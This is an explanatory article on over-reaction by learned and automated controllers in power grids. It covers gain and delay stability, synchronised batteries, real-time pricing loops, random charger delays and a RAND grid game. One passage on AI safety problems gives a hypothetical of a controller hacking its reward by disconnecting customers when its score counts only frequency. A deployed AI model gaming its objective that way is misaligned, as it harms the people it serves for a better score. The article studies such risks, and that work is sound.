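# Over-reaction of machine-learning controllers in power grids, and the safeguards against cascading shutdowns

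## How a grid stays in balance, and what a learned controller can change

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers and stores almost none of it. Generators therefore have to produce, at every moment, as much power as customers are drawing plus what is lost in the wires. Automatic controllers do most of this matching. Engineers have traditionally written them as explicit rules that set how many megawatts (MW) a power plant adds for each fraction of a hertz the grid's frequency falls. A learned controller does the same kind of job with a rule that machine learning has fitted to data or simulated experience.

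Researchers are developing learned controllers because conditions on the grid now change faster. Wind, solar and battery plants connect through inverters (power electronics) rather than heavy rotating machines, and some new customers, especially AI data centres, can change their demand by tens of megawatts in under a second. A controller that responds to a swing too strongly, too late, or in unison with many copies of itself creates a new imbalance. Engineers would call this an over-reaction, and at its worst it disconnects customers whom the original disturbance would not have affected. Investigators have so far not attributed any known blackout to a learned controller. The evidence on the risk comes from theory, simulation, and real incidents in which conventional automation over-reacted.

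### What frequency and voltage show

Most large generators are synchronous machines, whose rotors turn in step with the grid's alternating current, at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the shortfall is at first met by energy drawn from the rotors' motion, so the rotors slow down and frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and frequency rises. Apart from brief swings between regions, frequency is the same across the whole interconnected grid, so a meter at any wall socket can show whether the entire system is in balance. Most balancing controllers use the frequency deviation, the difference between the measured frequency and 50 or 60 Hz, as an input.

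Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains the fields in lines, motors and transformers without doing any net work. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so a shortage lowers the voltage nearby. The location of demand therefore matters as well as its total. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, a report for the non-profit Energy Systems Integration Group, point out that a single 500 MW facility at one connection point behaves differently from 500 MW spread over thousands of customers, even if total regional demand is the same. If reactive demand exceeds what nearby equipment can supply, voltage recovers late after a fault or becomes unstable.

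### The layers of response

The first response to a power shortfall is inertia, a physical effect that needs no controller. Energy in the spinning rotors covers the shortfall from the instant it appears. Hidalgo-Gonzalez, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues write that the more inertia a grid has, the more slowly its frequency changes when an imbalance occurs.

Droop control follows within seconds. Each participating generator measures frequency and changes its output in proportion to the deviation, without outside instruction. A droop of 4% means that a 4% fall in frequency would raise a generator's output from zero to its full rating. Many units also have a deadband, a narrow range around nominal frequency in which they do not respond, to avoid wear from trivial fluctuations. Droop control halts a fall in frequency but cannot restore it to nominal, because the extra output lasts only as long as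 the deviation.

Automatic generation control (AGC) corrects that defect. A central system sends new instructions to power plants every few seconds and returns frequency to nominal over a few minutes. *MegaWatt Mayhem* (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, follows the industry in calling droop primary control and AGC secondary control. In tertiary control, operators adjust the generation schedule by hand so that the fast reserves are free again.

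Protection relays and automatic load shedding are separate from this sequence. They act only when a measurement crosses a threshold, and then within a fraction of a second. A relay opens a circuit breaker to protect a line or generator from damage, using only measurements from its own location. When frequency or voltage falls too far, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to avoid a total blackout.

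Relays protect equipment well, but they can also spread a disturbance. In a cascade, each disconnection overloads or disturbs other equipment until that disconnects too. Either a surplus or a shortage of power can start one. Shamseldein and colleagues describe a sequence in which a large block of demand drops off, frequency rises, and over-frequency protection disconnects generators, leaving the grid short of power. They also describe how sudden load loss can cause large swings of power between groups of generators. A poorly set relay may respond to such a swing as if it were a fault and disconnect a healthy transmission line.

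The main defence is a planning rule called N-1. Operators must run the grid so that if any one of the N components in service is lost, even the biggest generator or the busiest line, the rest stay within their limits. After a loss, they adjust the system so that it could withstand another.

The rule presumes that components mostly fail one at a time, but an event on 10 July 2024 shows how that presumption can weaken. A fault in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern half of North America, caused about 1,500 MW of voltage-sensitive demand to drop off simultaneously, much of it in large data centres. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz before controls brought it back. Shamseldein and colleagues, who recount the event from an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), judge the deviation manageable because that interconnection is so large and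 had ample reserves. They worry that facilities with similar equipment, control philosophies or protection settings may respond alike to one disturbance over a wide area. Their account involves no learned controller, but the concern is relevant to learned control because copies of one trained controller would share far more than their settings.

### A sudden rise of 1,000 MW

For example, a 50 Hz grid might have rotating machines online with a total rating of 30,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and an inertia constant, H, of 4 seconds. H is the energy stored in the rotors divided by the machines' rating, so these rotors hold 120,000 megajoules, enough to supply full rated output for 4 seconds.

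Demand now jumps by 1,000 MW, and no plant has yet responded. The rotors give up 1,000 megajoules in the first second, or 0.83% of their store. Because kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, speed falls by half that percentage, about 0.42% a second. In symbols, with f₀ for nominal frequency, ΔP for the shortfall and S for the total rating:

df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S) = −(50 × 1,000) / (2 × 4 × 30,000) ≈ −0.21 Hz per second

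Droop determines where frequency settles after the fall. At 4% droop, a deviation of 2 Hz would make the plants increase their output by the full 30,000 MW. The grid needs 1,000 MW, one thirtieth of that, so frequency settles one thirtieth of 2 Hz low, at about 49.93 Hz. AGC then removes the remaining 0.07 Hz deviation.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats all the machines as one mass and assumes that every plant takes part in droop and has spare capacity. If only half of them take part, frequency settles 0.13 Hz low. The calculation also leaves out the dip before frequency settles. If the plants cover the missing 1,000 MW in an even ramp over 5 seconds, the shortfall averages 500 MW during the ramp, and frequency drops by about 0.52 Hz before it starts to recover. That is nearly eight times the final deviation when every plant takes part. Batteries that covered the same gap in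 half a second would limit the drop to about 0.05 Hz. Fast control matters more as rotating machines retire, because halving the inertia constant doubles the initial rate of fall to 0.42 Hz per second, though it does not change where frequency settles.

A fast response can also overcorrect. If the same batteries deliver 2,000 MW when 1,000 MW is missing, the grid has a surplus of 1,000 MW, frequency rises at 0.21 Hz per second, and every other controller on the system begins to respond to a disturbance that the batteries caused.

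### What a learned controller measures and commands

A controller at a single battery or solar plant usually has only local measurements of frequency, how fast it is changing, the voltage at its own terminals and perhaps the battery's charge. A controller in a control room can also use line flows, the output of every large plant and a demand forecast. Controllers differ even more in their possible actions, which include setting a battery's output, shifting generators' set-points, regulating voltage through reactive power, opening and closing lines, and disconnecting customers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) draws on studies of voltage regulation by inverters, frequency control in small isolated grids and emergency load shedding, among others. A wrong battery command can often be reversed within a second if the controller detects the error,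 but disconnected customers may wait much longer to get their power back.

Fast-acting learned controllers vary in design. In *Stability-Constrained Learning for Frequency Regulation in Power Grids with Variable Inertia*, Feng, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) propose an inverter controller that adds a neural network to an ordinary linear rule, so that droop-like behaviour remains underneath the learned part. They want this because inverter-based generation makes frequency change faster and leaves inertia low and variable. In *Data-driven Control Design Schemes in Active Distribution Grids*, Karagiannopoulos, Dobbe and colleagues consider local distribution networks, which carry power over the last few kilometres to customers. They note that operators already rely on local rules for solar units, wind turbines and batteries, partly because such rules need no communication. Machine learning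 can fit such rules to imitate the choices of a central optimiser with full information.

Much of what the industry calls AI does not control grid equipment directly. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a survey for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, mostly covers forecasting, monitoring and assessment, such as predicting demand and renewable output, estimating the state of the grid, spotting oscillations, and judging whether the system would survive a fault. Viebahn (2022) likewise describes AI as decision support for operators, with an example from congestion management at TenneT, a transmission operator. A forecast or recommendation can be badly wrong and still do no harm, because a person or a conventional controller stands between it and the equipment. The distinction between these tools and controllers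 is not always clear. The survey also includes fault detection, and a learned fault detector connected directly to a circuit breaker is a controller, even if its designers don't call it one.

Many of the controllers that do act come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The procedure runs in a loop, nearly always inside a simulator. At each step the program reads the state of the simulated grid (s) and chooses an action (a) by its current rule, or policy. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a number, the reward (r). A simple reward for frequency control might be

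r = −(Δf)² − c × u²

where Δf is the frequency deviation, u is the power that the controller used, and c is a weight that the designer picks. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. After many thousands of simulated disturbances, the policy can be very good at earning reward. Nobody has specified its response to any particular deviation, and no engineer need ever have seen it written down.

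The weight c reflects a judgement about how heavily to penalise strong corrections, and if it is too low, training favours forceful responses. Training also optimises an expected value, which can hide a rare disaster. For example, suppose a cautious policy incurs a penalty of 2 in every run, while a bold one incurs 1 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 500 in the last. Training prefers the bold policy because its average penalty is only about 1.5. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) raises this objection to virtually all the foundational actor-critic methods, a common family of algorithms, in power distribution, because they optimise an average and so remain open to failure where the bad outcomes are much worse than the good ones are good.

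Training by trial and error is another problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (2024), a review, notes that training relies heavily on random actions, some of which will violate safety limits, and reports that engineers consider it unacceptable to use ordinary reinforcement learning directly on a real grid. Researchers have developed "safe" variants in response, many of which add a penalty for breaking grid limits and raise it as violations accumulate. According to *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, these variants protect almost exclusively the finished policy and offer no protection during training. This is harmless in a simulator but becomes serious if a controller keeps learning after engineers connect it to the grid.

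Staying in the simulator also has a drawback, since the policy will be no better than the simulated grid. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard test problems that researchers built with grid operators, starts from the position that existing methods struggle with the complex dynamics, randomness and hard physical limits of real systems. This assessment is significant because it comes from people who want reinforcement learning to succeed on the grid.

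### How large and how fast demand now swings

AI data centres have become the standard example of demand that changes faster than conventional power plants can adjust their output. While a large model is being trained, thousands of processors compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls with them. Shamseldein and colleagues, citing a 2025 NERC white paper, put these swings at tens of megawatts, and at more than 100 MW for the largest clusters and heaviest workloads. The swings may repeat from less than once a second to tens of times a second.

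Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues cite EdgeTunePower's figure for a 50 MW data centre whose demand rose by 24 MW, nearly half its capacity, in about 0.3 seconds. They also report fluctuations of up to 90% within seconds for some AI workloads. Sajadi, Za'ter and colleagues (2026), in *Power Grid Infrastructure for AI Data Centers*, describe load that drops from full use to near idle within seconds when a training run saves a checkpoint (a copy of its progress). They report smaller changes over milliseconds, from hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because larger clusters produce larger swings and the publications do not all describe the same kind of event.

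On the example grid above, a 100 MW step would initially move the frequency by only 0.02 Hz per second and shift its settling point by less than 0.01 Hz. One such swing is a nuisance, but engineers worry about larger and repeated swings. Single sites can now exceed 1,000 MW, and 90% of 1,000 MW is close to the jump in the worked example, although this calculation combines two separate figures and doesn't describe a measured event. Repeated swings matter because a grid has natural rhythms, and a modest push at the right rhythm can build into a large oscillation. Shamseldein and colleagues group the dangers by the frequency of the swings. Below about 1 Hz, swings can make distant groups of generators oscillate against one another. Between roughly 1 and 2.5 Hz, they can excite generators that are close together, such as units in one power station. From 5 Hz upwards, they can twist turbine shafts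 and fatigue the metal.

A rise in demand that takes 0.3 seconds is over before AGC sends its next instruction. Sajadi and colleagues note that all conventional resources, even those the industry regards as fast, ramp much more slowly than a data centre, while batteries and other inverter-based equipment come closer to matching it. Researchers are designing learned frequency controllers for this equipment. Data centres could also smooth their own demand, for instance with batteries, and connect only if they keep within ramp limits. Sajadi and colleagues suggest that regulators consider making this compulsory in the long term.

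The harm the swings do today is less certain than their size. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, estimate that AI activity adds between half an outage and one outage a year near data centres. They compared areas around data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models. They used release dates as a proxy because the dates and places of training runs are mostly unknown, and the study provides little evidence on whether fast swings, higher average demand or something else causes the outages. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that put AI at 14% of data-centre workloads, well behind ordinary cloud computing.

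### Where over-reaction can come from

Researchers began studying the safety of learned grid control some years before AI data centres became a grid problem. In an early paper, *Learning to control in power systems*, Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) drew on taxonomies from AI safety research to set out four concrete safety problems. They illustrated these with one case in frequency regulation and one in the control of a distribution system, and showed measures that reduce the risk. They wanted designers to treat safety as a central aim from the start.

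*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents in machine-learning systems into five research problems, all of which can occur on a grid. A controller may cause side effects, for example by holding frequency steady with battery charge that the evening peak will need. It may hack its reward, for example by cutting off customers during a shortage if its score counts only frequency. Supervision may be too slow to do often, as when a detailed simulation of the whole grid takes so long that training has to use a cruder one. Exploration may be unsafe, for the reasons given above. And conditions may shift, so that a controller trained at an inertia constant of 4 seconds has to operate on a windy night when the constant is 2 seconds.

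For over-reaction in particular, the routes are these:

- With excessive gain, a controller commands so much power for each unit of measured error that it overshoots.
- With delay, a correction that was the right size when the controller computed it arrives after other plant has already filled the gap.
- A badly chosen reward teaches a controller that a violent or unnecessary action costs little.
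- A false measurement, from a faulty sensor or an attacker, prompts a real correction to an imbalance that does not exist.
- Distribution shift puts a controller on a grid that responds more sharply, or more slowly, than the one on which it trained.
- Through interaction, many controllers that each behave well alone answer the same deviation together and supply the correction several times over.

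Conventional controllers can have most of these problems too, since droop settings can be too steep and sensors can fail under any control rule. But problems with learned controllers are harder to identify in advance. An engineer can read a droop controller's gain on a data sheet, whereas a neural network's gain can change from one operating point to the next, so someone has to search for the point at which it is too high. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) tested the effect of false measurements by adding deliberately designed noise to the data that learned controllers received. The tests assumed very little about an attacker's knowledge or abilities, and many of the controllers were not robust. The paper also criticizes the field's heavy reliance on synthetic test systems and the lack of public code for much of the research, which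 make such weaknesses hard for outsiders to find.

Tests of a single device are least likely to reveal over-reaction caused by controllers interacting. If five hundred battery controllers read the same frequency in the same tenth of a second, they may over-react together even though each passed every trial on its own. Jin's (2025) survey of reinforcement learning for electric energy systems has a separate chapter on the safety of several learning controllers working together.

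## Theory: corrections that are too strong, too late or made by too many at once

A loop simple enough to work through by hand shows how over-reaction arises. A controller measures the imbalance at regular intervals, and each time it adds a correction equal to g times the measured value. The number g is its gain. Each correction stays in place until the controller changes it, much as AGC instructions do. If e(k) is the imbalance at step k, and nothing else on the grid changes, then

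e(k+1) = e(k) − g × e(k) = (1 − g) × e(k)

Each correction multiplies the imbalance by 1 − g, where g is the controller's gain. The imbalance dies away only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so g has to lie between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 clears the imbalance in one step. Between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots every time, but by less each time. Above 2, the overshoots grow. With g = 2.5, the factor is −1.5, so a 1,000 MW shortage becomes a 1,500 MW surplus and then a 2,250 MW shortage.

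On a real grid, the swings would stop growing once batteries and power plants reached their maximum output. The grid would then keep swinging between those limits unless protection relays disconnected something first.

### A measurement that is one step old

Real controllers act on old information, since sensors, communication links and computation all take time. If the measurement is one step old, the loop becomes

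e(k+1) = e(k) − g × e(k−1)

To find out when this settles, suppose that the imbalance multiplies by the same factor z at every step, so that e(k) = z^k. Substituting that and dividing by z^(k−1) gives

z² − z + g = 0

The two roots of this equation multiply to g. When g is above 1/4, they are a complex pair, each of size √g, and the imbalance oscillates. The oscillation shrinks only if g is below 1, so the one-step delay lowers the limit on the gain from 2 to 1. At positive gains up to 1/4, the roots are real and between 0 and 1, and the imbalance fades without changing sign. A designer who wants no overshoot can therefore use a gain of up to 1 when there is no delay, but only up to 0.25 when the measurement is one step old.

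The table follows a shortage of 1,000 MW through six steps. Negative numbers are surpluses.

| Gain | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, no delay | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 31 | 16 |
| 1.5, no delay | 1,000 | −500 | 250 | −125 | 63 | −31 | 16 |
| 2.5, no delay | 1,000 | −1,500 | 2,250 | −3,375 | 5,063 | −7,594 | 11,391 |
| 1.5, one step late | 1,000 | 1,000 | −500 | −2,000 | −1,250 | 1,750 | 3,625 |

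The same controller, with a gain of 1.5, is safe in the second row and unsafe in the last. Longer delays lower the limit on the gain further. For a delay of d steps, the limit is 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2)), or 0.62 for two steps and 0.28 for five.

Delay is a particular hazard for learned controllers because training can produce a gain that works only without delay. Under the example reward in the previous section, with error and correction both in megawatts and training that looks one step ahead, the gain that maximises the reward is 1/(1 + c), where c is the weight on strong corrections. A small c therefore gives a gain just under 1, which is nearly perfect in a simulator without delay. On a grid with a one-step delay, a gain of 1 makes the error oscillate indefinitely, repeating the sequence 1,000, 1,000, 0, −1,000, −1,000, 0. Training in a simulator that includes the delay would lead to a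 lower gain, but the simulator's designers need to know the delay to include it.

A neural network controller's gain varies with the size of the imbalance. If there is no delay, the imbalance is certain to shrink as long as the ratio of correction to imbalance stays between 0 and 2 at every size. A network might have a ratio of 0.5 for imbalances of 100 MW and 2.5 for those of 1,000 MW. It would pass tests with small disturbances, but the first large one would set off the growing swings in the third row.

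### Ten controllers on one measurement

Suppose ten batteries each have a gain of 0.3. One battery tested alone cuts a 1,000 MW shortage to 700 MW, then 490 MW, with no overshoot. But if all ten read the same measurement and act in the same step, their combined correction is 3 times the imbalance. Each step then multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 3 = −2, so a 1,000 MW shortage becomes a 2,000 MW surplus, then a 4,000 MW shortage.

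Six such batteries together would still be stable, with a combined gain of 1.8. A seventh would raise the total to 2.1 and make the loop unstable, even though no individual battery had changed. If measurements are one step old, the loop is stable with at most three batteries. The example assumes that each battery responds to the whole grid's imbalance and has enough power to deliver its full correction. A small device's gain is tiny relative to a whole grid, so in practice it may take thousands or millions of devices to cause instability, but their gains add up in the same way.

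The combined over-correction is worse when the controllers are copies of a learned controller and each copy was trained as the only one in its simulator. Each would then have learned to clear most of the imbalance alone. Ten copies with a gain of 0.9 each have a combined gain of 9, so together they would apply a correction nine times the size of the imbalance.

Staggering is one remedy. The batteries take turns, and each waits for a fresh measurement that already includes the effect of the battery before it. After the first turn 70% of the shortage is left, after the second 49%, and after all ten

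0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

which is 28 MW of the original 1,000. The ten batteries now have an effective gain of 0.97 for the whole round, where they had 3 when they acted together. With N batteries of gain g the figure is 1 − (1 − g)^N. As long as each gain is below 1, this stays below 1 however many batteries join.

Staggering makes the correction slower. If a new measurement arrives every 4 seconds, the round takes 40 seconds, and after the first 4 seconds 700 MW is still missing. Frequency on the example grid of the previous section would fall too far in that time, so staggering is too slow for the first few seconds of frequency control. It suits slower tasks, such as returning frequency to nominal or deciding when to charge a car. It also requires the measurement to update between turns. If all ten batteries act on the same measurement, the combined gain is 3 again.

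Dividing the gain among the batteries would be faster. Ten batteries with a gain of 0.1 each clear the shortage in one step with no overshoot. But whoever sets the gain has to know how many batteries will respond. If forty respond, the total gain is 4 and they supply four times the shortage in that step. If only two respond, they supply a fifth of it. A central controller can count the participating batteries and adjust the gain, but a battery that measures only the frequency at its own socket can't tell how many others are responding.

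### Demand that follows the price

A price can take the place of the measurement. When electricity is scarce, its price rises and customers use less, so a price that changes every few minutes works as a controller for demand. Economists have long favoured passing wholesale prices on to households and firms because this should flatten peaks in demand. In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) pointed out that passing prices on also closes a feedback loop, and worked out when that loop is stable.

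In this model, the system operator knows what electricity costs to produce but not what it is worth to customers. The operator has to predict demand for the next interval, and in the simplest version it assumes demand will be the same as in the last one. It then sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level of demand. Customers adjust their use to the price. If the price is too high, they cut back. The operator then predicts low demand and sets a low price, and in the next interval customers all use more.

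Whether these swings shrink depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which consumption changes when the price changes by 1%, and the price elasticity of supply is the same measure for production. Roozbehani and colleagues define the market's maximal relative price elasticity, θ, as the largest value of the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity. They prove that the market is stable if θ is below 1.

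Near the equilibrium price, each deviation is about −θ times the one before, so θ corresponds to g − 1 in the simple loop, and a θ of 1 matches a gain of 2. With θ at 0.8, a price 10% too high is followed by one 8% too low and then one 6.4% too high. With θ at 1.2, the deviations still alternate in direction but grow from 10% to 12% to 14.4%.

A market that is stable may still be jumpy. If random disturbances keep hitting demand, the average change in supply from one interval to the next can be as large as

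C / (1 − θ)

where C depends only on the size of the disturbances and the change is on a logarithmic scale, so it is roughly a percentage. The bound is 2C when θ is 0.5 and 10C when θ is 0.9. It is only a ceiling, and actual volatility may be well below it. The stability condition is also stricter than it needs to be. In one of the paper's own examples the ordinary elasticity ratio is 2 and the market is stable all the same, which the researchers show with a generalised form of elasticity.

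Better forecasting from past data helps only a little. In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, replacing the simple prediction with weighted sums of earlier demand could not stabilise the market from every starting point once θ was above 1.05. It did help close to equilibrium, up to a θ of about 3. Demand that does not respond to price steadies the market, so a few customers on real-time prices do little harm, but a large share of demand following those prices is a concern. The researchers expected storage and automated demand response to raise the elasticity of demand. Software that learns to minimise a household's bill would presumably do the same.

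This theory of prices leaves out much of the grid. Its model assumes that lines are never congested, generators have no limits and there is always enough reserve, and it does not include frequency.

Demand can surge even when it has no effect on the price. *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) simulates a million consumers who all see the same price, which fluctuates around an average of 1 regardless of their demand. Each consumer has a flexible task, such as running a washing machine, and a highest price they will accept. When the price drops to that level, the consumer uses one unit of electricity, and their acceptable price falls to a random lower value because the need is met for now. Otherwise, at each step, there is a one in a thousand chance that their acceptable price jumps to a random higher value, because the need has grown.

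In the simulation, an average of 979 of the million consumers were drawing power at any one time. If they had acted independently, that number would typically have varied by about 3%. Instead, it reached peaks of more than 100 times the average. Consumers waiting for a low price accumulate while prices are ordinary, and one unusually low price then makes them all start drawing power together. Prices more than three standard deviations below the average occurred 0.14% of the time and accounted for 16% of all consumption.

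The consumers have no contact with one another and do not intend to act together. They also benefit, paying 0.65 on average when the average price is 1. The surges still occurred when Krause and colleagues changed how often consumers needed power and how the price fluctuated, and even when they used the history of the Dow Jones share index as the price. However, they call it a toy model, and the hundredfold peaks are in flexible demand only. The model leaves out everything that people use at fixed times, which is most of the load on a real grid. A real supplier would also raise the price when a surge began, but with a delay in the price, that would bring back the loop described by Roozbehani and colleagues.

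### Batteries that follow the imbalance price

Some European grid operators already use a price in this way deliberately. Every large supplier, generator or trader in these markets is a "balance responsible party", which pays for any difference between its scheduled and actual power over each 15 minutes. In the Netherlands, TenneT publishes the imbalance price in real time. It lets companies depart from their schedules if that helps the system as a whole, and pays them when it does. The industry calls this passive balancing. TenneT also publishes *Balance delta*, a table that shows minute by minute how much balancing power it has requested and at what prices.

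Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, written for the Swedish research body Energiforsk, say that passive balancing brings in cheap resources that cannot take part in the formal reserve markets, and can do so before the operator has to call on expensive ones. They add that companies respond to imbalance prices even where the rules forbid it, because the incentive remains. They also list "overreaction" as a risk of passive balancing, and say that TenneT and the Belgian operator, Elia, encourage the practice.

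Some evidence suggests that overshoot has already happened on the Dutch grid. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a study in the Delft University of Technology repository, deals with companies such as Zonneplan, which run many home batteries as a group. It reports that the sudden, widespread and simultaneous use of passive balancing had unintended consequences, including oscillations in the system. Measurements published by TenneT would be stronger evidence than the researchers' statement, and would show how large the oscillations were.

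The best numbers come from a simulation of Belgium in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026). It takes the country's minute-by-minute imbalances and reserve bids for 2023 and adds batteries that respond to the published price, which they receive two minutes late, as they do in Belgium. The batteries follow a crude rule. They discharge at full power above one price, charge at full power below a lower one, and do nothing in between. The researchers tuned these thresholds on 2022 prices for owners with different appetites for risk.

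The operator's balancing costs fell most, by about 12.5%, with 200 MW of batteries. Beyond that the savings shrank, and from 450 MW the costs were higher than with no added batteries, because the operator had to buy reserves to undo the overshoots.

Such a rule can easily overshoot. If a shortage of 100 MW pushes the price above every threshold, 450 MW of batteries discharge and turn it into a surplus of 350 MW. The price drops, and after a two-minute delay the same batteries start charging at 450 MW, which creates a shortage of 550 MW. This is an extreme case, since the batteries in the simulation have different thresholds and limited charge, but a rule that is either fully on or fully off has a very high gain when the imbalance is small.

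Two findings suggest that the market would not correct this by itself. First, battery owners continued to make money after total costs had begun to rise, although each megawatt earned less as more joined. Second, settlement uses the average imbalance over 15 minutes, so a surplus in one minute cancels a shortage in another, even though the grid has to cope with both. As the simulated fleet grew, the minute-by-minute imbalances clearly changed while the 15-minute averages hardly moved.

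The price formula makes some difference. Under Belgium's current formula, the most expensive activated bid from the slower, manual reserves can set the price for everyone, even if the operator needed very little of it. Bruninx and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that Elia has proposed. One smooths the jump in price at the edge of a deadband of 25 MW either side of balance, and it performed much like the current formula. The other averages the prices of the reserves by volume, so extreme prices are rarer and fewer batteries respond at once, which lowers the gain of the whole fleet. It was slightly worse with few batteries but the cheapest of the three from 300 MW of batteries upwards.

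An operator could also use dual pricing, paying companies less for reducing the imbalance than it charges them for worsening it. Most companies then do best by sticking to their schedules. TenneT (2021) consulted on keeping a form of dual pricing that it had introduced in 2001. Dual pricing also discourages useful responses along with excessive ones. Publishing prices sooner shortens the delay, which raises the gain that the loop can tolerate, but it also lets more companies take part, which raises the gain itself.

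The simulation adjusts reserves once a minute, while Elia does so every 4 seconds, and it leaves out the sharing of reserves with neighbouring countries, so Belgium could not use the 450 MW figure as a planning limit. The controllers are also not learned, since a person wrote the rule and only the thresholds came from data. However, the Dutch regulator ACM studied algorithmic energy trading and found programs ranging from simple rules to advanced machine learning. It said that in many cases the human trader only monitors how the algorithm performs.

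Bruninx and colleagues think that operators could encourage owners to use more advanced controls that account for their own effect on the price and for how others react. They note that earlier work with reinforcement learning mostly optimised a single participant's profit. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) gives less reason for optimism. Its players learn by experience-weighted attraction, a model in which people come to favour choices that have paid off or would have. Even in an idealised setting, a significant fraction of the games settled into a pattern where the players together over-corrected and created an imbalance in the opposite direction. The study concludes that better design can reduce this risk but cannot remove it. If that is right, improving how each battery pursues its own profit will not be enough to prevent over-correction.

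### Random delay in car chargers

Britain has written one defence against synchronised devices into law. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* cover chargers sold for private use, which government guidance for sellers defines as domestic or workplace use. By default, the regulations steer charging away from peak hours, which they define as 8am to 11am and 4pm to 10pm on weekdays. This creates a new problem at 10pm, when thousands of chargers may start at once.

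Regulation 11 therefore requires a random delay. By default, a charger draws a new delay of up to 600 seconds, to the nearest second, each time the rule applies. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely, so that delays can be spread over a longer period as more people buy electric cars.

Suppose that 100,000 chargers of 7 kW are due to start at 10pm. Without the delay, 700 MW of demand would appear at once, and frequency on the previous section's example grid would begin to fall by about 0.15 Hz a second. With delays spread evenly over 600 seconds, demand rises by 70 MW a minute, which power plants can follow, and drivers wait five minutes on average. With 1,800 seconds, demand rises by 23 MW a minute and the average wait is fifteen minutes. Either wait hardly matters to a driver whose car will stand there until morning.

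Random delay is weaker than the staggering described earlier, because the chargers don't take a new measurement while they wait. None of them stays off because others have already started, so the full 700 MW is on by 10.10pm. The delay removes the sudden jump in demand but doesn't reduce the total. It would also be useless for fast frequency control, because a battery that waited several minutes would miss the event.

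According to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a page by the charger manufacturer myenergi, chargers are exempt from the delay while they provide demand-side response, which means changing their consumption at the request of a network or supplier. The exemption makes sense because such a response is often useful for its speed. But these chargers are also the most likely to act on one shared signal, and only the company that sends it can stagger their responses.

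### RAND's grid game

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, examines what happens to a grid as more of its operators adopt AI. It adapts a 2020 game by Wang and colleagues with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy on behalf of groups of customers, decide how much to take on. Each player pursues its own benefit, but all of them suffer a heavy penalty when production and consumption do not match. The paper tracks total welfare, which is the players' combined benefits minus costs and the mismatch penalty.

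The players follow a procedure called partial spatial adaptive play. At each step, communication faults cut off some players at random, and the program picks one player to reconsider its choice. If that player is still connected, it selects an action a with a probability that rises with the payoff u(a):

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / (sum of exp(T × u) over all available actions)

A high T makes the best action almost certain. A lower one leaves room for poor choices.

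In this model, "AI" means one of four advantages, which the researchers tested one at a time: AI-enabled players could choose any possible action, while the others could choose only actions close to their present one; AI-enabled players acted more often; they had communication faults half as often; or they had a higher T. For each advantage, the researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 players of each kind, and also to six players of only one kind. They ran every combination 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

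Only the wider choice of actions led to a worse outcome. With one AI-enabled generator and one AI-enabled aggregator, welfare rose slowly towards its maximum, near 0 on the model's scale. With three of each, it rose faster and stayed fairly steady. With more, it rose faster still, but in more and more runs it then dropped to about −4.5 million and did not recover.

Tapia and colleagues trace this to rare mistakes. A player with every option open will occasionally make a bad choice that is also very large. The next player may be unable to make up for it because it is the wrong kind of player, its own options are too narrow, or it makes a mistake too. Players limited to small changes make small mistakes that others can absorb, so a majority of them steadies the system. In the model, players without AI simply have fewer options. Nothing in it corresponds to the claim, made in a later RAND article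 for general readers, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

The failure therefore arises differently from that of the ten batteries. Players in this game take staggered turns, each responding to the latest state of the grid, so they cannot all respond to the same shortage at once. That may partly explain why acting more often did no harm here. The effect of speed could well be different if many players moved together.

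The result is tentative for other reasons too. The formula above decides every player's choices, so none of them has a learned controller. The researchers could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and they say their findings may be specific to this algorithm and its settings. The paper is also a working paper, which RAND publishes to invite comment before formal editing or peer review. Most importantly, the game measures economic welfare and does not model overloaded lines or failing substations, so a fall to −4.5 million is a loss of welfare and does not show how many customers would lose power.

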